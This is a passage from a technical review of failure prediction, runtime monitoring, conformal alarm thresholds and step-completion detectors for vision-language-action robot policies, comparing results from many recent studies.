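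The head ranked tasks by difficulty about as well as Römer and colleagues' two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.75. It scored 500 starting positions in 0.8 minutes of GPU time instead of 38.8.

Keller and colleagues also tried counting the demonstrations for each task, and this did at least as well, at 0.82. At the start of the experiment, the VLA had demonstrations for only three of the ten test tasks. It succeeded on those 70% to 88% of the time and almost always failed the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups looked good. Once the model had some practice on all ten, no score predicted well which attempts at the same task would fail. The better of their two heads had an AUROC of 0.61, and the pair of models 0.55. Part of the reason is that the same starting position often led to success on one run and failure on the next. These differences between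 runs accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes, and no check made before the arm moves could have predicted them.

Because each head needs little compute, a robot can have one for each input. If someone covers the wrist camera, the head for that camera responds and the one for the instruction doesn't, so the robot could ask someone to check the lens instead of asking what the user meant. But separate heads can miss odd combinations of inputs. When the instruction and the scene were both familiar, but the scene contained none of the objects in the instruction, the heads that read each input on its own detected nothing. Keller and colleagues' heads for the whole model, which read the inputs after the VLA has combined them, detected the mismatch almost every time.

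*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) measures coverage with random coin flips. It gives every moment in the demonstrations its own random string of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the string from the VLA's representation of that moment. The network can learn the string exactly if a situation occurs once, but if similar situations occur 100 times with different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average squared value of the output's entries is therefore about $1/n$ for a situation that occurred $n$ times.

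The network also uses the step number. An open gripper is normal before a grasp, but after the robot has supposedly lifted the bowl, it probably means the bowl is still on the counter.

### Deciding how long to go without looking

Executing several actions before looking again reduces drift, as Zhang and colleagues showed, but it delays the robot's reaction when something slips. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, adjust the number of actions to how certain the model is about each one. Their score for action $i$ in the chunk is

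$$U_i = \frac{r^2}{1-r}\,\big(D + r\,T_i\big),$$

where $D$ is again the number of dimensions in an action and $r$ is the share of the path from noise to finished chunk that is still to go. They take the reading at $r = 0.1$. To get $T_i$, they nudge the partly formed action in each dimension, measure how much its velocity in that dimension changes per unit of nudge, and add up the results. A negative $T_i$ means that the flow is drawing nearby versions of the action together. If they all converge on one point, a seven-dimensional action has a $T_i$ of −70, so the bracket is 7 − 7 = 0 and there is no uncertainty left. If $T_i$ is zero, $U_i$ is 0.078.

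The robot then averages the uncertainty over the first action, the first two, the first three and so on, and stops just before the average rises most sharply. With uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the averages are 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.26. The biggest jump comes with the fourth action, so the robot executes three and looks again. (There is also a minimum number of actions.)

On simulated tasks with moved objects, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 47.2% with a fixed length of ten actions to 49.2%. An earlier method, which samples 20 chunks and measures their spread, reached 48.7%. Generating a chunk took 68 milliseconds with the fixed length, 204 with the new method and 583 with the earlier one. The gain is small, and some of it may come from looking more often, since the robot made 28 predictions per attempt instead of 22. In a separate kitchen simulator, the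 new method did about as well as the best fixed length with 15% fewer predictions.

This rule only changes how often the robot observes its surroundings. It compares the actions within one chunk, so the robot still executes part of the chunk even if confidence is low throughout. A team that wants the robot to stop or call for help also needs a confidence threshold.

Uncertainty can also change how the model processes each image. *SCALE* (2026) describes a VLA that takes in more of the scene and considers a wider range of actions when it is uncertain, without making extra predictions. This improved success in simulated and real tests. Trying a wider range of actions seems sensible when the gripper is empty, but riskier when the robot is holding a glass.

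### From a doubtful action to a failed task

All of these checks use the model's state to predict whether the task will succeed, and they can wrongly predict either success or failure.

Suppose a bowl has two good places to grip it, one 4 centimetres left of its centre and one 4 centimetres right. The VLA aims for each half the time, to within about a millimetre. Across many sampled action chunks, the gripper's target position has a variance of about 16 cm², even though the success rate is 100%.

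Now suppose the bowl should go on a plate that someone has moved 10 centimetres. The VLA has memorised the old position and goes there every time, again to within a millimetre, so the variance is 0.01 cm² and the success rate is 0%. A rule that stops the robot when the variance is high would allow this failed attempt, even though it would stop the good one.

| What the check measures | Two good grasps | Same wrong place every time | Extra cost |
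|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | False alarm | Missed | Almost none |
| Spread of sampled chunks | False alarm | Missed | About 500 ms for 20 chunks |
| Flow-field uncertainty | Passed | Missed | About 140 ms |
| Disagreement between two models | Passed if both learned both grasps | Caught if the models disagree | 32–89 ms and a second model |
| Disagreement after weight noise | Usually passed | Caught if the noise changes the target | Four more predictions |
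| Coverage by demonstrations | Passed if the scene is familiar | Caught if the move changes the representation enough | Very little |
| Success, learned from outcomes | Passed | Caught if the training data include such failures | Labelled successes and failures |

Flow-field uncertainty handles the two grasps well because it looks at one nearly finished chunk. The total variance splits into two parts,

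$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid g)\big]}_{0.01} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid g]\big)}_{16},$$

where $a$ is the target position and $g$ is the choice of grasp. By the time the chunk is 90% formed, the model has settled on a side, so only the small part remains. Ben-Ami and colleagues tested this on a task with two coffee pots, which the robot could put on the stove in either order. The spread of sampled chunks rose much more than the flow-field score did. The robot made 15% fewer predictions with the flow-field score and succeeded just as often, in 75% of attempts.

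Token probabilities have the same weakness as sampled chunks, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give an even simpler example of it. If demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random while moving the arm, a VLA that copied them perfectly would give "open" a probability of 0.5. This would lower the confidence score even though opening or closing the gripper would make no difference to the task.

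Errors from a memorised plate position are harder to detect. In one of Lee and Har's simulated attempts, π0.5 picked up a bowl and put it where the plate used to be. Their score crossed its threshold before the robot failed, so weight noise can expose this kind of mistake, but not reliably. On one set of tasks with moved objects, where π0.5 succeeded only 21% of the time, their score's AUROC was 0.640. Sampling scored 0.484, which is what we'd expect if the model often made the same mistake each time. Comparing two models carries a similar risk, because Römer and colleagues' pair share their pretraining and fine-tuning data and could both have memorised the same position.

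Coverage heads are the most likely to detect that the plate has moved, but they don't measure whether the change matters. The better of Keller and colleagues' heads distinguished an instruction with one misspelled, unimportant word from the original with an AUROC of 0.97. Blacking out the wrist camera was just as easy to detect, and the robot then failed every time. Mild image noise raised the score of the wrist camera's head but didn't reduce success.

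Only a check that learns from outcomes addresses the question directly, and its usefulness depends on what it can learn. Huang and colleagues use labelled successes and failures to convert their coverage score into a probability of success, which is more useful to an operator than a raw count. But the probability only rises or only falls as the score increases, so the conversion can't change which of two attempts looks safer. If the VLA always fails in a familiar state, the score still ranks that state among the safest. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' predictor can learn that gripper uncertainty is harmless during one part of a task and serious during another, if its training data contain both.

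## Detecting failure while the robot is moving

A runtime monitor tries to predict whether the whole attempt will fail, rather than relying on the VLA's confidence in its next action. It updates a failure score each time the VLA predicts an action chunk and raises an alarm if the score gets too high. The robot can then stop, back up or call someone.

### How SAFE works

Earlier detectors usually needed separate training for each task, which is impractical for a VLA that accepts any instruction. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained one detector on many tasks and tested it on new ones.

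They first let the VLA attempt a range of tasks and label each rollout as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark when things went wrong. At each prediction, they save the VLA's internal features, the list of numbers in its last layer just before it turns them into an action. A small two-layer network $g$ converts each list $e_k$ into a single number, and the failure score is the running total:

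$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_k)\big)$$

Since $\sigma$ keeps every term between 0 and 1, the score can rise by at most 1 per prediction. Training pushes the score towards this maximum in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. Another version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a small network that keeps a memory of earlier features. Both versions add less than a millisecond to each prediction.

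This can work on new tasks only if different failures produce similar features inside the VLA. Gu and colleagues plotted the features of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, and found that those from failing rollouts moved into the same region across different tasks. In one rollout, the features moved there after the robot dropped a pot. Most of this model's failures in simulation involved unstable movements that took the arm into odd positions, which probably explains the overlap.

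SAFE was evaluated on the ten long LIBERO tasks, with three kept for testing, and in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, on four tasks for each of two robots. The experiments on a real arm used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as putting a lid on a pot, again with three tasks kept for testing.

In LIBERO, the simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts always last longest. A detector that only counted seconds would therefore look perfect in this kind of test. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting all rollouts of a task to the same length before scoring them.

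| Policy and tasks | SAFE AUROC, familiar tasks | SAFE AUROC, new tasks | Best alternative, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.747 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.603 |

The table shows the running-total version. Some alternatives beat it in two rows, but they sample ten action chunks at every prediction, which made the VLAs 1.5 to 2.2 times slower. The best result from raw token confidence was an average of 0.616 on new tasks.

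The result on the real arm matters most to anyone who wants to use such a monitor, and at 0.642 it is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Successes and failures on this arm didn't separate clearly in the plots either. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common.

### A threshold that changes with time

The monitor needs a score threshold for raising an alarm, and false alarms become more likely over a long rollout because the score is checked many times. Suppose the VLA makes 60 predictions in an attempt and each has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm. If the false alarms were independent, the monitor would interrupt 45% of successful attempts.

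Functional conformal prediction limits the false-alarm rate for the whole attempt. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, give the full calculation. The designer collects successful rollouts that the detector didn't train on and divides them into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and the usual spread around it, $w_t$. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, the designer finds the moment when the score was furthest above average, relative to the spread:

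$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

The designer then sorts these values and picks a cut-off $h$ in the usual conformal way. With 19 rollouts and a 20% limit on false alarms, $h$ is the 16th smallest. The alarm threshold at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t.$$

This method reduces a rollout to its peak, much as KnowNo reduces a multi-step plan to its lowest probability. Each rollout contributes one number, so the ordinary conformal argument applies. A new successful rollout has at least an 80% chance of having $D$ below $h$, in which case its score stays under the threshold at every step.

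Suppose successful attempts score 0.10 on average at the start, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.30 during the grasp, with a spread of 0.20. If $h$ is 1.5, the threshold is 0.175 at the start and 0.60 during the grasp. A score of 0.40 would therefore raise an alarm at the start, where successful attempts rarely score that high, but not during the grasp.

Park and colleagues used their own detector on LIBERO to compare this band with two simpler rules: a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a constant threshold set by split conformal prediction. The table shows balanced accuracy.

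| Threshold | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, familiar tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.707 |
| Constant, calibrated | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.729 | 0.703 |
| Time-varying band | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.892 |

The band made a large difference for π0 and almost none for OpenVLA. A constant threshold must be above the highest normal peak, so it is too high for the rest of the attempt. On new tasks with π0, the calibrated constant threshold scored 0.890 when Park and colleagues weighted successes and failures by how common they were. Since 84% of π0's attempts succeed, the two figures imply that this threshold raised very few false alarms but caught fewer than half of the failures.

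The band also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that step 40 is roughly the same stage of the task in every attempt. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant threshold instead because its real-world attempts varied too much in length, particularly on a task with a drawer.

Calibration data are often scarce too. For familiar tasks on a real arm, Park and colleagues had at most 12 calibration rollouts per group of tasks, which left about eight for choosing $h$. Eight rollouts are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 9.

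### Finding the moment when things went wrong

SAFE treats every moment of a failed rollout as an example of failure, including the first few seconds, when the arm may have been doing everything right. Park and colleagues' detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns from the same labels but doesn't apply them to every moment. Its main training loss compares one failed rollout with one successful one:

$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big)$$

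The loss falls as the highest score in the failed rollout rises above the highest score in the successful one, until the gap reaches the margin $m$. The rest of the failed rollout can keep a low score. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in score in each failed rollout and pushes the average score after that rise above the average before it.

On new LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.834 with OpenVLA and 0.892 with π0, compared with 0.775 and 0.801 for SAFE. The labelling seems to be the main reason, because accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points when Park and colleagues trained an otherwise identical detector with the failure label on every moment. On a real arm running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.914 and 0.972 on two groups of tasks, compared with 0.797 and 0.878 for SAFE, although each group contained only one new task.

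The score can also help the robot avoid failures. Park and colleagues had π0 generate several action chunks at each step and execute the one with the lowest failure score, which raised its success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%.

People can also mark when a failure began, but watching every video frame by frame takes a long time. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) have people do this for only 15% of the rollouts. They first train a detector on rough automatic labels, which mark a moment as suspicious if consecutive action chunks disagree or if the movements are unusually large. People then mark the failures in the rollouts where this detector is least certain, and the detector is trained further on those labels.

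Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on three LIBERO tasks and tested them on seven new ones, a harder test than SAFE's. They used AUROC to measure how well each detector separated failing moments from normal ones. On the new tasks, FailureSpot scored 0.905 with π0, compared with 0.766 for SAFE. With π0-FAST, it narrowly led the best alternative, 0.858 to 0.839. With OpenVLA, it scored 0.665, slightly below SAFE's 0.677.

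Most of the detector's performance came from the human labels. With the automatic labels alone, the AUROC for π0 was 0.307, which means the detector tended to rate failing moments as safer than normal ones. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same missed grasp, and its action chunks agree with one another while it does so. OpenVLA more often freezes, and π0-FAST tends to swing its arm around, so a rule that works for one VLA may be wrong for another.

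### Monitoring without examples of failure

Collecting failures can break things, and a team may have few recorded failures. VLA-FAIL uses only the demonstrations used to fine-tune the VLA and some calibration rollouts. It raises an alarm if either of two signals crosses its threshold.

One signal is action consistency. If the VLA predicts 50 actions and executes 20, the remaining 30 overlap with the start of its next prediction. Seligmann and colleagues measure how far apart the two predictions place the gripper. They divide this distance by how far the gripper is about to move, since a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. A single change of plan is normal, so they smooth the signal heavily over time.

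The other signal is the distance between the VLA's current features $f$ and those from its training data:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

$\mu$ is the average of the training features, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and which of them vary together. The distance $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations relative to the usual variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and an uncorrelated one has a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to $d^2$ for the first and 25 for the second.

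Seligmann and colleagues tested the method on six real tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. They scored failure detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches every failure without a false alarm. The combination averaged 0.77 with π0.5 and 0.94 with X-VLA. STAC, which also compares overlapping chunks but samples 32 of them each time, averaged 0.78 with π0.5 and 0.48 with X-VLA. VLA-FAIL added 1% to 2% to prediction time, whereas STAC was too slow to run live.

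They conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but their results only weakly support this. Action consistency alone averaged 0.83 with π0.5, and with X-VLA it averaged about the same as the combination. The combination's worst score on any task was slightly higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.60 for consistency alone. The combination raises an alarm when either signal does, so a noisy signal can make it perform worse than the good signal alone. On a kitchen task with π0.5, consistency alone scored 0.99 and the combination scored 0.74.

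Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both signals can miss a failure that involves no erratic motion or high uncertainty. If the robot stops or ignores part of the instruction, its plans may still agree with one another and its features may look ordinary.

### Turning doubt into a request for help

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses the token probabilities of π0-FAST to calculate four values for each token in an action chunk: its entropy, its negative log-probability, and estimates of the uncertainty from ambiguous data and from missing knowledge. A small transformer takes these values in order and outputs the probability that the robot should ask for help before it executes the chunk.

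They trained one version of this network on strong labels and another on weak labels. For the strong labels, an expert judged whether each action chunk advanced the task. For the weak labels, they used only the outcome of each attempt and assumed that a failed attempt contained at least one step where the robot needed help. The main data came from a real arm in a toy kitchen, with 160 attempts in familiar setups and 469 with moved or new objects. The table compares both versions with a conformal threshold on entropy.

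| Method | Steps before first request, failed attempts | Requests per failed attempt | Requests per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong labels | 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Weak labels | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 |

Strong labels led to earlier requests than weak labels did, but also to about six times as many unnecessary ones. The better choice depends on who answers the requests. Someone standing next to the robot may not mind an extra one, but someone looking after 20 robots probably will.

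### Whether the alarm comes in time

Measuring delay requires deciding when a failure began, which isn't always clear. If a robot misses the same grasp five times, any of the five could count as the start. Gu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the moment they would have taken over. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 watch the videos and mark the first irreversible mistake, and four researchers who reviewed a sample agreed with it 90.7% of the time.

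By that measure, Hide-and-Seek's alarms on new tasks came before the failure on average, by 1.9% of the rollout with OpenVLA and 5.2% with π0. Alarms from SAFE's running-total version came after the failure, by 27.2% and 5.2%. In a 15-second attempt with OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek would give about 0.3 seconds of warning, and SAFE's alarm would come about 4 seconds after the failure. A running total takes time to build up, which probably explains much of the delay.

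A warning of 0.3 seconds is long enough to stop an arm, but not long enough for a person to walk over and take control. The averages also leave out failures the monitor missed, and a very early alarm can cancel out a very late one.

Some alarms predict a failure, and others detect something that has already gone wrong. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after only the first time step. Those scores probably reflected a hard task or an awkward starting position, because the arm had hardly moved and there was no mistake yet to detect. In SAFE's real-arm examples, by contrast, the alarm came after an object had slipped or the arm had frozen.

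Predicting a failure early and detecting one after a slip call for different responses. After an early prediction, the robot can try another method or ask for help before anything has gone wrong. But some of the attempts it abandons would have worked, given how much outcomes varied between runs in Keller and colleagues' tests. An alarm after a slip is based on stronger evidence, but the robot then has to recover from the slip.

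Designers can trade accuracy for speed by lowering the threshold or choosing a different signal. Seligmann and colleagues scored detection time from 0 (immediate) to 1 (the end of the attempt or never), averaged over different levels of precision. On simulated tasks with X-VLA, STAC was almost perfectly accurate and scored 0.31 for time. VLA-FAIL was a little less accurate, at 0.94, but detected failures sooner, with a time score of 0.18.

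### False alarms and missed failures

The conformal band limits how often the monitor interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. It doesn't limit missed failures, because it is calculated only from successful rollouts. A monitor that produced random scores would also satisfy the guarantee. With a 15% limit, it would raise an alarm in about 15% of attempts, whether they would succeed or fail, and so miss about 85% of failures.

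The limit applies to the share of successful attempts that raise a false alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Gu and colleagues describe an alarm under a 15% limit as a failure declared with a "nominal confidence" of 85%, which is easy to misread as an 85% chance that the alarm is right. Suppose a VLA succeeds in 84 attempts out of 100, as π0 roughly does on LIBERO. If the monitor catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 15% of the successes, it produces about 13 real alarms and 13 false ones, so about half of its alarms are wrong. Running several monitors at once can make this worse.

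Gu and colleagues point out that in dangerous settings a missed failure can be far worse than a false alarm, yet the guarantee they use covers only false alarms. A designer could calibrate on failed rollouts instead. With 19 of them, setting $h$ to the smallest of their peak values would limit missed failures to 5%, and the false-alarm rate would then depend on the detector's quality. However, this limit would hold only if new failures resembled the old ones, which is harder to rely on because robots can fail in so many ways. The guarantee would also count a failure as detected even if the alarm came after the bowl hit the floor.

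Neither form of calibration helps with a wrong subgoal, because the labels compare the result only with the command that the VLA received.

### New scenes and new wording

On new tasks, even the false-alarm limit is only approximate. Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of their five settings, including the real robot arm. In Park and colleagues' tests, successful rollouts had similar scores on new and familiar tasks, so the thresholds transferred fairly well, but this isn't guaranteed for other tasks.

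The monitor produces more false alarms if unfamiliar objects raise the scores of successful attempts, and it misses more failures if a change lowers the scores of failed ones. Recalibrating on successful rollouts from the new kitchen would restore the false-alarm limit, but it wouldn't make the monitor better at telling failures from successes. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.642 would still miss many failures.

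In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) therefore rerun the VLA after adding distracting objects or clutter to the scene, rewording the instruction, or both. They use the new rollouts alongside the originals to train a SAFE-style detector and calibrate its threshold. The test conditions included new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

They report the F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On a real arm, their method raised it from 0.748 to 0.805 with π0-FAST and from 0.409 to 0.541 with π0, though changing only the training data gave a higher π0 score of 0.584. But a monitor that raised an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.765 with π0-FAST and 0.732 with π0. F1 favours such a monitor when most attempts fail, as they did here, because it doesn't count successful attempts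 that were correctly left alone. Even allowing for this, the π0 result is too weak to rely on.

Changing the scene and the wording together worked better in simulation than changing either one alone. Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that a detector trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on real rollouts outperformed one trained and calibrated on their small set of real rollouts. Training in simulation could save a team from causing hundreds of real failures. The added rollouts don't restore the conformal guarantee, though, and the detector may do badly again on changes that nobody thought to include.

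## Checking whether a step is finished

A step may be unfinished even if no alarm goes off while the robot moves. *ReViP* (2026) describes false completion, in which a VLA's actions settle as they would at the end of a task, although the cameras show that, for example, the bowl is still on the counter.

The planner's next command depends on an assumption about what the last one achieved. For example, "Put the bowl in the microwave" makes sense only if the robot is holding the bowl. The rule for returning control to the planner therefore serves as a check on whether the last step is finished, even if the rule is only a timer.

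### Three stopping rules

The table shows how the three stopping rules in Hu and colleagues' study performed. The timer was set to 8 seconds per command, and the success detector was a vision-language model.

| Stopping rule | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner's time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

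The rule made little difference on short tasks, which don't need a sequence of commands. On long tasks, the detector's lead over the timer was a little more than twice its standard error, so the lead is probably real but not large. The lead looks bigger on reasoning tasks, but the detector's score there matches the best complete set-up's score to two decimal places, so one of the two scores may be a copying error.

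Ending each step after 8 seconds works fairly well for such a crude rule, probably because it involves no assumption about the outcome. The planner then checks the scene again and can repeat the command.

The simulator also gave the detector a list of which objects were touching, an advantage no real robot has. The detector's instructions counted an object as picked up when it was touching the gripper and not the table, which is often hard to see on camera. The 57.4% is therefore closer to what a very good detector could achieve than to what a team should expect in a kitchen.

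In the real-robot test with the fruits, the detector had no contact or simulator data. The complete system still did better than the naive set-up, which used a timer, and in one attempt it recovered after misplacing a fruit. But the two systems also differed in memory, reasoning and scene descriptions, so the test doesn't show how much the detector contributed.

### Why a false "done" does more damage

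Hu and colleagues then deliberately added errors to their simulated detector, either false "done" signals or false "not done" signals, with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, success rose slightly. At higher rates, false "done" signals reduced success drastically, while false "not done" signals reduced it only moderately.

Suppose the robot reaches for the plastic bowl and misses, but the detector reports "done". The planner's record lists the bowl as picked up, so the planner sends "put the bowl in the microwave", and the VLA moves an empty gripper towards the microwave door. If the detector then correctly reports that this second command has failed, the planner may repeat it, because its record implies that only the placing went wrong. To recover, the planner would have to notice the bowl on the counter in a new image and overrule its own record. It may still do so, which could be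 why a 10% error rate did no harm.

Suppose the robot is holding the bowl and the detector reports "not done". The VLA keeps control a little longer, and the next check may correct the error. With a 30% error rate, the chance of three such errors in a row is 2.7%.

One false "done" is enough to derail the plan, whereas a false "not done" has to keep happening. Frequent checks make this difference larger. If a grasp takes 8 seconds and the detector runs once a second, it has seven chances to end the step too early. With a 10% error rate at each check, only 48% of grasps would run to the end ($0.9^7$), and with a 30% error rate, only 8% would.

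These figures assume that errors are independent, as the ones Hu and colleagues injected were, but real errors may not be. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the bowl, it will probably still block it a second later. Hu and colleagues point out that a false "not done" could then keep a finished step running for a very long time. In their timer tests, long steps often used up the two minutes allowed for the task. A VLA that keeps going may also undo what it has just done. The simplest protection is to combine the detector with a time limit.

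Some systems require more than one "done" signal. In *GraphPoint* (2026), the planner moves on only when predicted progress exceeds 0.9 on two consecutive calls. This filters out an error on a single call, but not a misperception that lasts for both. The robot opens and lifts its gripper at each handover to the next step, so a false "done" while it is carrying a bowl would make it drop the bowl.

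In *HISTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent isn't a robot, but it has the same division between a planner and a VLA. Their test set had equal numbers of finished and unfinished steps.

| Detector | False "done" | False "not done" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 32.7% |
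| GPT-5.5 | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Detector trained for the task | 14.0% | 13.5% |

The trained detector is clearly the best, but a balanced test set makes it look more reliable than it would be in use, where most checks happen before the step is finished. If 90 of 100 checks fall on unfinished steps, the detector gives about 13 false "done" signals and 9 true ones. Requiring two "done" signals in a row would reduce the share that are false from 59% to about 19% if errors were independent.

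Tang and colleagues do require two in a row, and treat the result only as a reason to pause. The system then looks at current and recent images and records success, failure or "interrupted", meaning that it could confirm neither. It also takes back control when a step's time runs out. The agent reached its final goal in 25.0% of long tasks, compared with 10.7% when control returned at fixed intervals. The full system also had better memory and planning, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the stopping rule.

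A detector can also be built into the VLA. *SeqVLA* (2025) adds a small classifier to π0 that uses the same internal features as the action output and starts the next step when it detects that the current one is finished. This adds very little computation, but if π0 has mistaken one bowl for another, the classifier's input contains the same mistake.

### Withholding doubtful verdicts

Early planners that used feedback usually treated the success detector as always correct. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the robot instead asked a person when the detector's uncertainty was high.

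One study used the open model LLaVA and 142 images of robot attempts to compare three measures of confidence: the probability of the answer token, the entropy over possible tokens, and a percentage stated by the model. When asked whether the image matched the expected result, LLaVA was right 57.5% of the time. Discarding the least confident answers in stages and averaging the accuracy of the rest gave 0.65 for both token probability and entropy, and 0.44 for stated confidence. LLaVA often failed to state a percentage.

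In tests on a real arm, the robot asked a person about any LLaVA verdict whose entropy was above a threshold. Its success rates on three tasks were 70%, 80% and 70%, compared with 30%, 50% and 10% when it always accepted LLaVA's verdict. The person had to answer 22% to 32% of the checks.

Withholding verdicts can't explain all of this gain. On the drawer-opening task, LLaVA alone was right in 25.8% of checks, while the verdicts the robot kept were right 76% of the time. The robot withheld 21.8% of verdicts. Even if all had been wrong, removing them would have raised accuracy only to 33%. The two sets of attempts must have given the detector different situations to judge, perhaps because a "failure" verdict made the robot start the whole plan again. The experiment still supports asking for help, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

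### What newer judges miss

Today's vision-language models are much better judges than LLaVA was, at least in familiar settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several on recordings of completed attempts. On recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 91.9%. On recordings from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera, their scores fell to 77.8% and 73.9%.

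Chen's own model, RoboJev, was trained on more SO-101 recordings and given more frames per attempt. It scored 95.2% on that arm and 78.2% elsewhere. Its calibration error rose from 0.032 to 0.148, so a threshold chosen in one laboratory may not suit another.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The judges did well when success depended on an object visibly moving to a new place. On assembly tasks, where success depended on whether parts had made contact, none scored above 0.60. This is a serious weakness for a stopping rule, because many steps end with contact, such as a gripper holding a bowl or a door latching.

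Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of one of the stronger judges, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to interpret ambiguous evidence as success. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma 4's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. They read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, so this doesn't show how common the bias is. *Guardian* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for a judge trained to detect failures, which recognised 91% of successful attempts but only 76% of failed ones. If a robot relied on this judge to decide when a step was finished, it would move on after about a quarter of failed steps. RoboJev, however, tended to underestimate success in new laboratories. A team therefore needs to measure both error rates for its own judge and robot, since balanced accuracy weights them equally.

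Longer reasoning may not help, because Gemma 4's wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones. Having a model first crop the recording to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, but took about three times as much computation.

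Seeing the movement also helps. In new laboratories, RoboJev's AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.890, but only 0.776 when it was given just the final frame. Google DeepMind's July 2026 planner similarly switched from snapshots to live video for detecting success, to catch spills and slips, according to Hansen and Xu.

### How often to check

Hu and colleagues recommend a timer interval of 4 to 8 seconds. Shorter intervals generally improved success but required more computing, and performance dropped very little within this range. Their scenes were static, though, so 8 seconds may be too long if people are moving things around.

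Replanning more often doesn't always help much. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on four simulated tasks, with 50 attempts for each combination of model and task. The planner made a new plan after every two actions, halfway through the task, or only after as many actions as the task should need. In all three cases, it also replanned whenever an action failed.

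Replanning every two actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The paper concludes that the interval made no substantial difference, which may be slightly too cautious. If all three intervals were equally good and the combinations were independent, an interval chosen in advance would come first in at least 10 of them only about once in 2,000 experiments. The benefit is probably real but small, and some of it may come from this planner being able to replan more times in total. Each replan could also add a mistake to a correct plan.

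Information about the previous plan mattered more. Giving the planner that plan, with a record of which actions had worked, improved task completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28.2%. But it also seemed to make planners less likely to correct logical mistakes in the old plan. The record in these tests came from motion-planning software in a simulator. If it came from a success detector instead, an action wrongly marked as done could affect every later plan.

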